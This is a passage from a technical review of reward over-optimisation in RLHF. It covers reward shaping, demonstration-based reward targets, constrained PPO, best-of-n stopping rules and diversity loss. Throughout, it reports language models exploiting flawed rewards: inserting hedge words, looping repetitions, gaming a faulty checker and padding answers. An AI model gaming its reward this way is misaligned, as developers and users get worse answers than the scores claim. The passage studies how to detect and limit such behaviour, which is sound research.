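| Gemma2-2B | Score rose, win rate fell | Score rose as win rate fell, then both collapsed | Mostly stable |
| Gemma2-9B | Exploitation, then win rate fell to zero | Score rose without improvement, then win rate fell to zero | Mild decline late in training |
| Llama3.1-8B | Exploitation, then both collapsed | Stable | Win rate fell from 0.68 to 0.52 as score rose |
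| Qwen3-4B | Stable | Stable | Stable |

The worst failures look like breakdowns in training. In the A2C run with Gemma2-2B, the score first rose from about 4.5 to 5.5 while the win rate fell, which is exploitation. The score then dropped to about 1.7 and the win rate to 0.40. With PAR, the win rate stayed near 0.74. All such collapses happened with algorithms that have a critic, which supports the critic explanation.

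The best evidence for the other explanation comes from training Llama with GRPO, which has no critic. The win rate still fell by 16 percentage points while the score kept rising. With PAR the win rate fell less, ending near 0.62, so PAR's benefit doesn't come only from a steadier critic. But PAR's score also kept rising as its win rate fell, so it slowed the exploitation without stopping it. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains directly on the comparisons without a reward model, reached a win rate of about 0.74.

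Two results from the first set of experiments also suggest that the critic explanation is incomplete. Standardising the reward keeps it on a steady scale, which should help the critic, but the policy trained this way collapsed. The steeper curve that levelled off late also kept the reward between 0 and 1, but the policy still exploited it.

Fu and colleagues take PAR's smaller effect under GRPO as a sign that much of its benefit comes from the critic. Another possible reason is that GRPO standardises the rewards within each group of answers, which can undo PAR's levelling off, as it can in PPO's batches. If five answers score 3, 3.5, 4, 4.5 and 5 points above the reference, the best one gets a standardised reward of 1.08 with PAR and 1.41 without it. PAR may therefore have been less able to limit exploitation under GRPO.

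Researchers have found exploitation under other algorithms that don't use a critic. *MO-GRPO* (2025) reports that GRPO improved a Qwen model's translations into Chinese but led a Llama model to exploit one of its two rewards. The share of the Llama model's outputs that weren't in Chinese rose from 14.7% to 68.7%.

*Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a Llama 3 model whose answers grew longer as its reward rose, under an algorithm that compares each answer with the average of the others. The researchers interpret this as exploitation. When they changed the algorithm to make gentler updates, answer length stayed stable. How the policy is updated can therefore affect exploitation even without a reward limit or a critic.

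### How much PAR improves the best model

Qwen3-4B never collapsed with the unshaped reward, so PAR had little to improve. Under GRPO, the unshaped reward had a slightly higher win rate than PAR (0.84 compared with 0.81). Fu and colleagues suggest that Qwen's earlier training in reasoning made it less sensitive to the shape of the reward, but they didn't test this.

They also acknowledge that PAR does little to improve the best checkpoint (the best version of the model saved during a run). Training without reward shaping often produces a good policy before it goes wrong, so a developer who saved that version would lose little by not using PAR.

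PAR's main advantage is that it keeps the policy good for longer, so the exact stopping time matters less. The reward also levels off during this period, so developers can tell from the training curve when to stop. With the unshaped reward, they would have to keep testing the policy's answers to notice when they get worse.

Nearly all this evidence comes from judge models. As a check, two of the researchers compared 200 pairs of answers from the SFT model and the PAR model, which was Gemma2-2B trained with PPO on HH-RLHF. Counting a tie as half a win, PAR's win rate was 70.0% and 71.5% in the two researchers' judgments and 68.5% in GPT-5-nano's. The researchers agreed with each other on 78% of pairs and with GPT-5-nano on about 75%.

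This supports the claim that PAR improved the model. But the raters were PAR's developers, and they checked only PAR's answers, so their ratings don't confirm how far quality fell with the unshaped reward. Judging by the microchip answer, some of the decline was almost certainly real.

### Tests by other researchers

In *Discretizing Reward Models*, Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct independent test of a limit in training. They built reward models with a known flaw. Most of the comparisons used to train the reward models favoured answers that followed instructions correctly, but the rest favoured hedging words such as "possibly" and "maybe". They then trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with GRPO.

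When hedging made up 20% of the comparisons, training on the raw score improved correctness at first and then reduced it as the policy learned to hedge. Asked a riddle about something easy to get into but hard to get out of, the policy answered after 32 steps that it was "most likely a Casino". By step 112, it was inserting "possibly" where it made no grammatical sense.

The researchers tried clipping the most extreme 20% of rewards. This worked well when hedging made up 10% of the comparisons, but they call the result "disastrous" when it made up 20%. Clipping extreme scores can't remove a preference for hedging that also affects ordinary scores, so a limit may help against a small flaw in the reward model and fail against a larger one.

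Their own method gives the same reward to answers whose scores are too close to distinguish. To estimate how uncertain a score is, it scores each answer several times while randomly switching off a few of the reward model's connections. It then groups answers with similar scores and rewards each answer according to its group's rank. Unlike a ceiling, which removes differences only between high-scoring answers, this method removes small differences at every level.

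With the flawed reward models, the method allowed some hedging but preserved correctness. The researchers also tested it with four widely used reward models on mathematics and instruction-following tasks. It was clearly better than the raw score in 10 of 24 comparisons and never clearly worse. This suggests that exploitation can come from many small, meaningless differences in score as well as from a few very high scores.

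*Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested a plain ceiling on the reward without training the policy, using a reward model to steer a fixed language model as it wrote each answer. The ceiling barely changed the average reward with one steering method, from 3.26 to 3.29, and lowered it with another, from 3.10 to 2.96. The researchers say the ceiling reduced exploitation but hid real differences between good answers.

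These averages can't show how much exploitation the ceiling prevented, because they come from the same reward model that steered the answers. The researchers had also tuned the strength of the steering to stop short of exploitation, so there was little left for a ceiling to prevent. They also found min-max scaling inconsistent, and suspect that one extreme score can squeeze all the others into a narrow range. Min-max scaling's strong result in PPO training may therefore not carry over to other settings.

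Limiting the reward does not stop exploitation when exploitation already earns the highest reward allowed. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) used GRPO to train a model against a faulty automatic checker. The reward had a built-in limit because an accepted answer earned the maximum. The share of answers that the checker accepted rose from 69.5% to 99.4%, while the share that were correct fell from 30.5% to 2.2%. All five repeated runs showed the same pattern.

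This result also weakens the theoretical case for hard ceilings. In theory, training makes rejected answers rarer without changing the relative odds of accepted ones, so correctness should have risen on any prompt where the model was sometimes right and sometimes rejected. But wrong answers that passed the check replaced correct ones. This was more likely because over half of the starting model's accepted answers were already wrong. RCfD could have the same problem if a trick often reaches the demonstration's score.

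## Where should the limit sit, and what does finding it cost?

A limit on reward works best where quality peaks, which isn't always at the demonstrations' score. In the movie-review experiment, the policy with the lighter KL penalty scored half a point above the human reviews and still wrote good text. The alternative to stopping at the demonstrations' score is to measure the score at which quality peaks and train towards that.

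### Measuring the peak

Moskovitz and colleagues tried this in 2023 with GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. The model read part of a conversation from the DailyDialog dataset and wrote the next reply. The wording reward was METEOR, a metric that compares the words, synonyms and phrasing in the model's reply with those in the real one. The intent reward was 1 if a classifier found that the two replies had the same intent, and 0 otherwise.

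Human ratings would have been expensive, so the researchers built an evaluation score from six automatic measures. Three measured overlap with the real reply and three measured diversity, one of them based on length, with each group making up half of the score. The researchers chose measures that would rise and then fall as each reward increased, and didn't try to model human preferences. The experiment can therefore show how well a method handles a peak in the score, but not whether human ratings would peak in the same place.

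To find the proxy points, the researchers trained policies on one reward at a time with no KL penalty. Each time, the evaluation score rose and then fell, and they took the reward at its peak as the proxy point. They then fitted a surface to the evaluation score as a function of both rewards and took the pair of rewards at its highest point. This pair differed from the proxy points found separately, and training towards it gave better results.

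Proxy points found separately for each reward can be wrong because the two rewards are correlated, so training on one also changes the other. Suppose quality is 10 − (u − 3)² − (v − 3)², where u and v are the two rewards, and training on either reward raises the other by half as much. In a run that trains only on u, v is only 1.5 when u reaches 3, so further training still improves quality by raising v. Quality peaks at u = 3.6 in that run, and at v = 3.6 in a run that trains only on v. Using both values as thresholds gives a quality of about 9.3, while the best pair, (3, 3), gives 10.

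### How much the exact threshold matters

The thresholds for the constrained runs were 0.23 for METEOR and 0.48 for intent. The two methods that stay close to the reference model while meeting these thresholds, μ-PPO and ξ-PPO, had the best evaluation scores. ξ-PPO, which aims to match each threshold exactly, scored slightly higher, perhaps because the intent reward drifted past its proxy point under μ-PPO. All-PPO, which maximises reward below a ceiling, did worse, and the researchers attribute this to oscillation. Ordinary PPO also did worse, even though they had chosen its reward weights from ten trial runs, the same number they used to find the proxy points.

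Moving both thresholds by 10% in either direction lowered the final evaluation score. With lower thresholds, the score rose faster at first, because the policy soon reached them and could move back towards the reference model, but it levelled off lower. With higher thresholds, training put too little weight on the KL objective and pushed both rewards past the point where they were useful. For the intent reward, 10% is only about 0.05, so the threshold has to be fairly accurate to get the full benefit.

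A good threshold makes the length of training less important. When the researchers trained PPO and ξ-PPO for three times the 128,000 steps they had tuned them for, ξ-PPO was more stable. PPO's fixed weights suit only one length of training.

PPO-SAT, the squared-distance version, did worse than μ-PPO and ξ-PPO. Its formula is the closest of the four to RCfD's, but its poor result is weak evidence against RCfD because a fixed threshold works badly with the intent reward, which is either 0 or 1 for each reply. With a threshold of 0.48, a reply with the right intent gets −0.27 and one with the wrong intent gets −0.23. If training applied the formula to each reply, it slightly favoured the wrong intent.

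RCfD would have failed here for a different reason. The demonstration's score can't limit a reward that measures resemblance to the demonstration. Both rewards measure closeness to the real reply, which is also the demonstration, so it would score about 1 on both. RCfD would therefore push both rewards far past 0.23 and 0.48.

### Finding the thresholds in one run

Ten preliminary runs are practical with GPT-2 but take too much compute with a large model. Moskovitz and colleagues therefore tried to find the thresholds during a single run, using the Nelder-Mead method, a standard search procedure that needs no gradients. The search starts with three pairs of thresholds near the untrained policy's scores. The policy trains towards each pair in turn, and the researchers measure the evaluation score it reaches. The search then replaces the worst pair with its mirror image on the far side of the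 other two. If the new pair does well, the search tries another pair further in that direction. If it does badly, the search tries one closer in.

This run took 256,000 steps, or about 20 hours on one GPU, whereas ten preliminary runs and a final one, at 8 to 10 hours each, would take 88 to 110. The single run produced a strong policy, but the search sometimes stopped at a local maximum rather than the highest one. The researchers also warn that the range of achievable thresholds was small, so one of the starting pairs may already have been reasonable.

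The search still needs a measure of true quality throughout the run. It tries each pair of thresholds for at most an eighth of the run, so a full run involves about eight or more evaluations. If human raters did the evaluations, training would have to pause for each one until the ratings came in.

### A test with a learned reward model

Dai and colleagues later used ξ-PPO as a baseline in a setting closer to ordinary RLHF. Their gold model was an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 trained on 57,000 comparisons. They used it to relabel 30,000 examples, then trained proxy reward models of 774 million, 1.1 billion and 2.7 billion parameters on those examples. The policy was Alpaca-7B. To set the threshold, they ran PPO several times without a KL penalty, noted the proxy score at which the gold score began to fall in each run, and chose the most conservative of these values.

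ξ-PPO kept the proxy reward close to the threshold, but the gold score continued to change. Dai and colleagues conclude that the proxy reward alone may not be enough to tell when over-optimisation begins. ξ-PPO was also the least stable method they tested, and the length of its answers varied unpredictably. Their own method, which steers the policy away from tokens unlike the reward model's training data, outperformed all five baselines: ξ-PPO, PPO with and without a KL penalty, and two kinds of ensemble.

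The comparison may be somewhat unfair to ξ-PPO. Dai and colleagues were testing their own method, and they changed how ξ-PPO limits its multipliers because their runs had fewer steps. But the main result is easy to explain, because policies with the same average proxy reward can differ greatly in quality.

The threshold may also have been wrong for ξ-PPO. It came from runs without a KL penalty, while ξ-PPO is designed to minimise KL divergence. Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty widened the gap between proxy and gold scores, so the gold score may peak at a different proxy score when the training method changes. A developer would have to recheck the threshold with the training method they plan to use.

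### Using demonstrations to set a trade-off

Demonstrations may be most useful as a target when a developer has to balance several rewards. A model trained with RCfD on the reward model's preference score alone wrote summaries more than three times as long as the demonstrations, so Rita and colleagues added a second reward, the negative of the number of tokens.

The usual approach is to maximise the preference score plus α times the length reward. The researchers trained policies with different values of α to trace the trade-off curve between preference and brevity. The demonstrations' average lay on this curve, and the policy trained with α = 0.005 came close to that average.

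RCfD needs no α. For each reward, it computes the squared distance from the demonstration and standardises it within the batch, then adds up the standardised distances. The table compares the results, and its last column adds up the differences from the demonstrations on four traits that a judge model rated: success, factuality, naturalness and verbosity.

| Method | Preference reward | Tokens | Judged verbose | Distance from demonstrations |
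|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | 4.14 | 40.2 | 41% | 0 |
| RCfD, preference only | 4.17 | 138 | 87% | 0.76 |
| RCfD, both rewards | 4.23 | 39.4 | 40% | 0.30 |
| Weighted sum, α = 0.005 | 4.68 | 50.2 | 44% | 0.30 |
| SFT then DPO, stopped early | 3.64 | 69.6 | 60% | 0.35 |

RCfD came within one token and 0.1 points of the demonstrations. The weighted sum produced longer summaries with a higher preference reward and was equally close to the demonstrations on the judged traits. RCfD's advantage here is reaching the desired balance without a search over α, rather than writing better summaries. More than half of RCfD's remaining distance from the demonstrations came from naturalness, which the judge rated higher in RCfD's summaries.

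The published results also show that a weight like α is hard to interpret. By the stated formula, the policy trained with α = 0.005 earns 4.68 − 0.005 × 50.2 = 4.43. The policy trained on preference alone, with a reward of 5.64 and summaries of 95 tokens, earns 5.16 by the same formula, so training with α = 0.005 should have produced much longer summaries than it did. Training may have stopped short of the best policy or scaled the length reward differently. In either case, a developer couldn't have predicted α's effect from the formula, whereas RCfD's target of about 40 tokens directly specified a summary length.

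The second target also stops the model from exploiting the reward by padding its summaries, because a weak summary would have to match the demonstration's score in about the same number of words.

RCfD still weights the rewards implicitly, because standardising them gives each one equal influence within a batch. The weighting hardly matters if the policy can meet both targets. If it can't, perhaps because the model can't write anything both as short and as good as the demonstrations, the weighting determines how far the policy misses each target.

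### Comparing the costs

RCfD's main cost is its demonstrations, since paying people to write the 22,000 used for summarisation would be expensive. RCfD removes the need to search over β and α, but the researchers still searched over learning rates and batch sizes for every method.

Training with a KL penalty doesn't require demonstrations, but choosing the penalty's weight, β, takes repeated training runs. Rita and colleagues tried values of β up to 0.3 on the summaries and selected the one whose rewards best matched those of the demonstrations. Without demonstrations or some measure of quality, a developer can see how β changes the reward but can't tell which reward to prefer.

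Measuring the proxy point requires either repeated runs with judgments of true quality or one long run with frequent judgments. Of the three methods, only this one measures the peak in true quality directly, so it is most worth the expense when there is reason to think the demonstrations are far from that peak. If a developer can afford regular human ratings during training, stopping when the ratings fall is simpler. With several rewards, though, one may pass its peak while another is still useful.

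Combining the demonstrations with constrained RLHF would take far fewer than 22,000 of them, because it needs only an estimate of their average score. If their scores had a standard deviation of 2 points, 400 demonstrations would give the average with a standard error of 0.1. That average could then be the threshold for ξ-PPO, which adjusts the reward's weight during a single run. Neither team tried this. The combination would lack RCfD's separate target for each prompt, and Dai and colleagues' result shows that quality can change even while the average stays fixed.

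### Prompts without a demonstration

For prompts without a demonstration, Rita and colleagues' idea of predicting the demonstration's score runs into the arbitrary constant in each prompt's scores. A developer could avoid predicting the constant by sampling a few answers from the starting model and setting the target a fixed margin above their average:

target(x) = average score of the sampled answers to x + m

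The margin m is the average reward of the demonstrations minus that of the starting model's answers, measured on prompts that have demonstrations. In the summary experiment, the demonstrations averaged 4.14 and the starting model 0.45, so m would be 3.69. If the model's summaries of a new post averaged 2, the target would be 5.69. The constant shifts the sampled scores and the target equally, so it has no effect.

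This method has sampling error. If scores on a prompt have a standard deviation of 2, the average of 16 samples has a standard error of 0.5. A more serious problem is that a single margin is accurate only if people outperform the model by the same amount on every prompt. Where the model already writes as well as people do, the target would be too high and would encourage exploitation of the reward model.

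### When best-of-n should stop

A developer who uses best-of-n sampling instead of further training has to decide how many answers to draw. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, show how to calculate the best number. They replace each proxy score with its percentile u, the share of the model's answers that score lower. If q(u) is the true quality of an answer at percentile u, the average quality of best-of-n is

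Q(n) = ∫ q(u) · n · u^(n−1) du

with u running from 0 to 1. As n grows, the factor n · u^(n−1) puts more and more weight on the top percentiles. If those answers are bad, Q(n) eventually falls. The best n is the value at which the slope of Q(n) is zero:

∫ q(u) · (1 + n · log u) · u^(n−1) du = 0

As an invented example, suppose quality is q(u) = u − 0.5u⁵⁰, where u is the proxy score's percentile written as a fraction. Quality rises with the proxy score until about the 94th percentile, then falls to 0.5 at the top.

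| Answers drawn | Average percentile of the chosen answer | Average quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0 | 0.49 |
| 11 | 91.7 | 0.83 |
| 100 | 99.0 | 0.66 |
| 1,000 | 99.9 | 0.52 |

The best choice is 11 answers. With 1,000, nearly all the benefit of choosing is gone, although the proxy score is higher than ever.

Khalaf and colleagues' algorithm, HedgeTune, solves the slope equation using a sample of answers that have both proxy and true scores. The true scores could come from a judge model or from a reward model that takes too much compute to run on every answer. The same sample works for every value of n, so the developer only has to score it once, and the search needs no training runs.

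The method relies on a theorem that Q(n) has at most one turning point. Khalaf and colleagues state it for any true quality that is bounded and never negative, but those conditions are not sufficient. For example, if q(u) = u − u¹⁰ + 0.2u¹⁰⁰, Q(n) rises to 0.53 at n = 3, falls to 0.18 near n = 170, and then climbs back towards 0.20. The theorem does hold if quality rises and then falls only once as the percentile increases, as it would if the reward model failed only on its highest-scoring answers. A developer can check for additional turning points by plotting Q(n) over the whole range before trusting the solution.

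One test used 60,000 answers to a single prompt and a proxy built to differ from true quality only among the top-scoring answers. Even a small range of wrong scores matters, because best-of-n soon selects from it as n grows. If the scores are wrong for the top 5% of answers, best-of-14 chooses one of those answers about half the time and best-of-50 does so 92% of the time. From about 50 samples onwards, a gentler selection rule gave about 10% higher true quality than best-of-n.

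This rule, soft best-of-n, also draws n answers but picks one with probability proportional to exp(λ · score). At λ = 0 every answer is equally likely, and as λ grows the rule approaches ordinary best-of-n. Tuning λ lets a developer draw many answers without always taking the one with the highest score.

A second test used proxies trained on a gold model's labels, and in some runs a quarter of the labels were deliberately wrong. The test covered 800 prompts with 12,600 answers each. Where quality rose and then fell, HedgeTune found the turning point. In some runs the proxy's scores conflicted with the gold model's from the start, and the best policy was to ignore the proxy and pick an answer at random.

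Best-of-n could also give a first estimate, with little compute, of where to limit the reward in training. Gao and colleagues' curves of gold score against proxy score looked similar for best-of-n and RL, so a developer could find the proxy score at which best-of-n starts to lose quality and begin the search for a training threshold there.

Another way to stop is satisficing, which means accepting the first answer that is good enough. *Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025) applies this idea in SITAlign, a method that maximises one main reward as the model generates text and requires the other rewards only to reach acceptable levels. The researchers leave open whether this reduces over-optimisation. The main reward still has no limit, so any protection would have to come from the thresholds on the others.

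Satisficing on a single reward can do better than best-of-n because it treats all answers above the threshold alike, instead of favouring the faulty ones at the top. In the example above, accepting the first answer over the 90th percentile, as a 0.1-quantiliser would, gives a quality of 0.85, compared with 0.83 for best-of-n with the best choice of n. Raising the threshold to the 99th percentile lowers quality to 0.60, because the proxy badly overrates most of the answers that pass.

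## Does a lower target keep text natural and diverse?

Naturalness and diversity can change independently. A policy could lose diversity by writing the same polished summary of a post every time, or lose naturalness by writing different gibberish each time. Within-prompt diversity is how much a policy's answers to the same prompt differ, and across-prompt diversity is how much its answers to different prompts differ. A policy with only one summary for each post has no within-prompt diversity, but its summaries of different posts may still have little in common.

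### How researchers measure diversity

People or a judge model usually rate naturalness one text at a time. Diversity is a property of a set of texts, so researchers sample several answers and calculate one score for the whole set.

| Measure | What it compares | Sign of a diverse set |
|---|---|---|
| Distinct n-grams | Sequences of n tokens | Few sequences occur more than once |
| Embedding distance | Vectors that a network computes to represent meaning | The vectors point in different directions |
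| Self-BLEU | The word sequences that each answer shares with the others | A low score |
| NLI diversity | Whether sentences imply or contradict each other | Many contradictions and few implications |

For example, "the cat sat" and "the cat ran" contain four two-word sequences, of which three are distinct.

In *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023) used three of these measures, leaving out self-BLEU. They sampled 16 answers to each of 500 prompts. They measured within-prompt diversity by scoring each set of 16 answers and averaging the results. To measure across-prompt diversity, they scored a single set of 500 answers, one from each prompt.

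Measures of diversity can disagree. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, compared stories by a base model, which had not yet learned to follow instructions, with stories by a fully trained version. The trained model's wording was more varied (the distinct n-gram score rose from 0.23 to 0.80), but its stories were more similar (the embedding distance fell from 0.54 to 0.20).

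### A target for likely text

Rita and colleagues tested RCfD's effect on naturalness with a reward that is easy to exploit. A 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model read 64 tokens of a Wikipedia article and wrote up to 320 more. The reward was the average log-probability that a frozen copy of the model assigned to each token. The demonstration was the article's real continuation.

The table gives results for texts of up to 700 tokens. A judge model rated naturalness in the same way as for the movie reviews.

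| Text | Log-likelihood per token | Naturalness |
|---|---|---|
| Human continuation | −1.95 | 0.73 |
| Starting model, ordinary sampling | −2.28 | 0.20 |
| Starting model, temperature 0.96 | −1.96 | 0.33 |
| Starting model, nucleus sampling at 0.97 | −1.96 | 0.33 |
| Starting model, temperature 0 | −0.26 | 0.03 |
| Maximisation | −0.19 | 0.01 |
| RCfD | −1.94 | 0.33 |

Maximising reward led the policy to repeat itself. Given a prompt about a historic building, the Alexander Briggs House, it wrote that the building's design "was inspired by the Alexander Briggs House" and then repeated the prompt many times. A model can easily predict a passage it has just read, so repetition earns nearly the highest possible reward. RCfD's policy described an arched entrance and Gothic Revival details, and claimed that the house had hosted amateur fencing championships. This reads more like an encyclopedia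 entry, though the details may not be true.

RCfD therefore prevented the loops and made the text more natural than the starting model's. But its text was still less than half as natural as human text, even though its score almost exactly matched the human score.

Two changes to sampling worked equally well without any training. Lowering the temperature makes likely tokens more likely, and at temperature 0 the model always picks the most likely one. Nucleus sampling at 0.97 keeps only the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to 97%. Rita and colleagues point out that RCfD needs only demonstrations and no assumptions about how to adjust sampling, but trying a few temperatures takes far less compute than a reinforcement learning run.

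A target also helps little when maximisation hasn't damaged the text. In the summary experiment, naturalness was 0.98 for unpenalised maximisation and 0.97 for RCfD, compared with 0.80 for the demonstrations. For movie reviews, where unpenalised maximisation ruined the text, a light KL penalty restored naturalness at least as well as RCfD.

### Why people don't write the likeliest text

If a coin lands heads 90% of the time, the most likely sequence of 100 tosses is 100 heads, but this happens only about once in 38,000 attempts. A typical sequence has about ten tails and a log-likelihood of about −0.33 per toss, compared with −0.11 for all heads.

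Similarly, when people write, they choose a fairly predictable word at most points in a sentence, but over a few hundred words they make many less predictable choices. They have a reason to, because readers learn nothing new from text they could have guessed. Rita and colleagues cite 2020 work by Holtzman and colleagues, which found that choosing the most likely text can give worse results than adjusting its likelihood to suit human readers.

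This makes log-likelihood an unusually good reward for RCfD. If a model copied human writing perfectly, its samples would have the same average log-likelihood as human text, so a higher average is as much a sign of error as a lower one. With a preference score, a summary that scores above the demonstration may simply be better.

### Does RCfD make text more diverse?

Rita and colleagues say that RCfD promotes more diverse text, but they report no measure of diversity. They measured average rewards, how closely the distribution of rewards matched that of the demonstrations, and a judge model's ratings. They also note that RCfD's texts differ from the demonstrations, but this doesn't show that the texts differ from each other.

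For the Wikipedia experiment, the published scores do set a limit on within-prompt diversity. Entropy measures how evenly a policy spreads its probability over different texts:

H(π) = −Σ π(y) log π(y)

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) gives an identity that connects entropy to the KL penalty:

−KL( π ‖ π_ref ) = H(π) + Σ π(y) log π_ref(y)

The last term is the policy's average log-likelihood under the reference model, which also supplied the reward in this experiment. KL divergence is never negative, so the policy's entropy can't exceed the negative of this average log-likelihood.

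For texts of equal length, maximisation therefore left at most 0.19 nats of entropy per token, equivalent to choosing among 1.2 equally likely tokens. RCfD allowed up to 1.94 nats, or about seven tokens. The starting model had 2.28 nats, or nearly ten tokens. So the lower target allowed far more diversity than maximisation, but RCfD's policy must still have had less entropy than the starting model. Some of the lost variety was probably the incoherence that made the starting model's text unnatural.

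A learned preference score sets no such limit. A policy could write the same summary of a given post every time and still get RCfD's highest reward, as long as the summary's score matched the demonstration's. RCfD's loss also grows with the variance of the scores, so it favours a narrower range of scores without encouraging more varied text.

### How training narrows a choice between good answers

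Even small differences in reward can remove diversity if training continues long enough. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that maximising average reward is enough to cause this loss of diversity, and that a KL penalty only counteracts it.

A simple model of training shows how a target might help. Suppose each step multiplies an answer's probability by exp(0.1 × reward) and rescales the probabilities to add up to one. Two summaries start equally likely and score 4.0 and 4.2, and the demonstration scores 4.0. Under maximisation the rewards differ by 0.2, so after 500 steps the second summary is about 22,000 times as likely as the first. Under RCfD the rewards are 0 and −0.04, so after 500 steps the first is only about seven times as likely as the second.

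In practice, once every answer scores close to the target, RCfD's batch standardisation enlarges the small remaining differences and brings back much of the pressure. Equal rewards also don't guarantee variety. According to *Beyond Mode Collapse* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026), methods such as GRPO tend to reinforce the first high-reward solution they find and stop exploring alternatives. Experiments are therefore needed to show whether RCfD preserves more diversity than maximisation.

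### What happened to diversity after RLHF

Kirk and colleagues provided the first thorough evidence on the whole RLHF process. They trained a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model to summarise Reddit posts, first by SFT on people's summaries and then by PPO with β = 0.05. GPT-4 judged the RLHF summaries better than the SFT ones. But within-prompt diversity was much lower after RLHF, in both wording and meaning, although the NLI measure of diversity hardly changed.

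Across-prompt diversity fell only slightly. To see whether the reward model caused this drop, Kirk and colleagues also tested best-of-16 sampling from the SFT model. Across prompts, its summaries were about as diverse as ordinary SFT samples or more diverse, in both wording and meaning, and GPT-4 preferred them to those from RLHF. So selecting for a higher reward doesn't in itself make summaries of different posts more alike. Kirk and colleagues didn't report within-prompt diversity for best-of-16.

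More extreme optimisation can do much more damage across prompts. Stiennon and colleagues' most heavily optimised policy ended summaries of unrelated posts with "pls halp". A reward target could plausibly prevent this repetition, but so could a KL penalty.

Kirk and colleagues found no meaningful loss of diversity in models trained to follow general instructions. They suspect that their diversity measures work poorly on long answers. RLHF also made the answers longer, which can distort the comparison.

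#### Changing the KL penalty

Kirk and colleagues expected a stronger KL penalty to restore some diversity, but raising the penalty coefficient β lowered both quality and within-prompt diversity. This is the best evidence against assuming that less reward means more diversity. The pattern can't hold for every β, because an extremely strong penalty would leave the policy identical to the SFT model, which is more diverse.

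Other experiments found the opposite. *SuperHF* (2023) trained LLaMA with an alternative to PPO that repeatedly fine-tunes the model on its own outputs. Without a KL penalty, the model earned the highest rewards but wrote nearly identical completions. With a KL coefficient of 0.35, rewards were slightly lower and the completions were about as varied as the starting model's. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) also found that diversity kept falling without a KL penalty. Adding the penalty preserved diversity if the starting model was reasonably capable, but somewhat reduced training accuracy.

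These results don't show that the lower reward preserved the diversity. A KL penalty directly rewards entropy, by the entropy identity, so it can protect diversity regardless of its effect on the score. RCfD lowers the score without adding any reward for entropy.

The same identity suggests why a penalty might sometimes fail. Its other part rewards text that is likely under the reference model, and rewarding likely text alone produced the loops in the Wikipedia experiment. The two parts balance in the exact solution, but imperfect training might not reach that balance. This is only a possible explanation for Kirk and colleagues' result.

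A policy can also appear close to the reference model after it has stopped giving many of that model's answers, depending on the direction in which KL divergence is measured. Suppose the reference model writes ten summaries of a post equally often, and training makes one almost certain and gives each of the others a probability of one in a million. The usual penalty measures KL(π ‖ π_ref), which is only 2.3 nats here, so at β = 0.05 it subtracts only 0.12 from the reward. The reverse measure, KL(π_ref ‖ π), is about 10 nats, because it averages over the summaries that the reference model would have written. *ARMOR* (2026) reports that as β was raised, KL(π ‖ π_ref) fell sharply but KL(π_ref ‖ π) fell much more slowly.

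### How much diversity disappears before reinforcement learning?

Karouzos and colleagues traced the loss of diversity through the training of Olmo 3, an open family of language models. They tested 13 versions, each with 7 billion parameters, on 15 tasks and generated 16 answers per prompt.

The Think models were trained on 2.3 million reasoning examples generated by two other language models. The Instruct models started from the first Think model and were trained on 2.2 million examples from a wider range of sources. Both groups then went through DPO and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The RL-Zero models were trained without SFT or DPO.

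The table shows the change in within-prompt diversity at each stage, measured by embedding distance, as a percentage of the base model's diversity.

| Models | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Diversity remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | None | None | −7 | 93% |

The Think models lost diversity almost entirely during SFT, before they had trained on any preferences or rewards, so a lower reward target afterwards could hardly have restored it. In the Instruct models, DPO and reinforcement learning together accounted for 28 of the 66 points lost. A gentler objective in those two stages could therefore have prevented at most about 42% of the loss.

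This is only a rough upper limit, and it may not apply to RLHF with a learned reward model. Kirk and colleagues found a large loss of diversity after SFT, perhaps because their SFT model had learned from summaries by many people and still had plenty of diversity to lose. Karouzos and colleagues likewise suggest that DPO removed more diversity from the Instruct models because those models had more left. The Instruct models also inherited some effects of Think training, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the SFT data.

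Longer SFT on the same data can make a model's output less diverse. *When RL Fails after SFT* (2026) compared a moderately trained model with one trained until it had almost memorised its examples. The average entropy of the model's next-token predictions fell from 0.184 to 0.024 with the longer training. Accuracy on mathematics problems rose slightly with a single attempt, from 15.2% to 15.8%, but the gain from allowing several attempts fell from 15.3 points to 11.2.

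#### Useful and useless diversity

Some diversity is lost only because the model makes fewer mistakes. If a model gives five different answers to a sum, at least four are wrong, and training should remove them. Karouzos and colleagues therefore measured diversity again among correct answers only. They found that 83% of the drop remained on a test of following precise instructions, 57% to 64% on mathematics, and less than 10% on one programming test.

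The loss of variety is harder to justify in creative writing, which has no correct answer. A judge model preferred the Think and Instruct models' stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time, but the effective number of different stories per prompt fell from 6.9 to about 2.6. RL-Zero kept nearly all of the base model's variety, but the judge preferred its stories in only about half of its comparisons. RL-Zero hadn't been rewarded for creative writing, so its result doesn't show that better stories have to be less varied.

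#### Losing diversity while quality improves

Shen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, studied RLHF at ByteDance with models of about 25 billion and 150 billion parameters. The entropy of the models' answers fell throughout training, while test scores rose at first and then declined. Stopping training when the scores peaked would therefore have avoided their decline but not the earlier loss of diversity.

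Shen and colleagues' reward model compared each answer with a reference, either a known solution or the best of several SFT answers. A score of 0.5 meant that the two were equally good. Answers to about 90% of newly collected prompts scored above 0.5, but when the researchers read them, they found that many were worse than the references. Exploitation of the reward model was more frequent and severe at higher scores. This supports a target near the reference answer's score as a way to limit exploitation, but it doesn't show that such a target would have kept the answers diverse.

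### When annotators prefer familiar text

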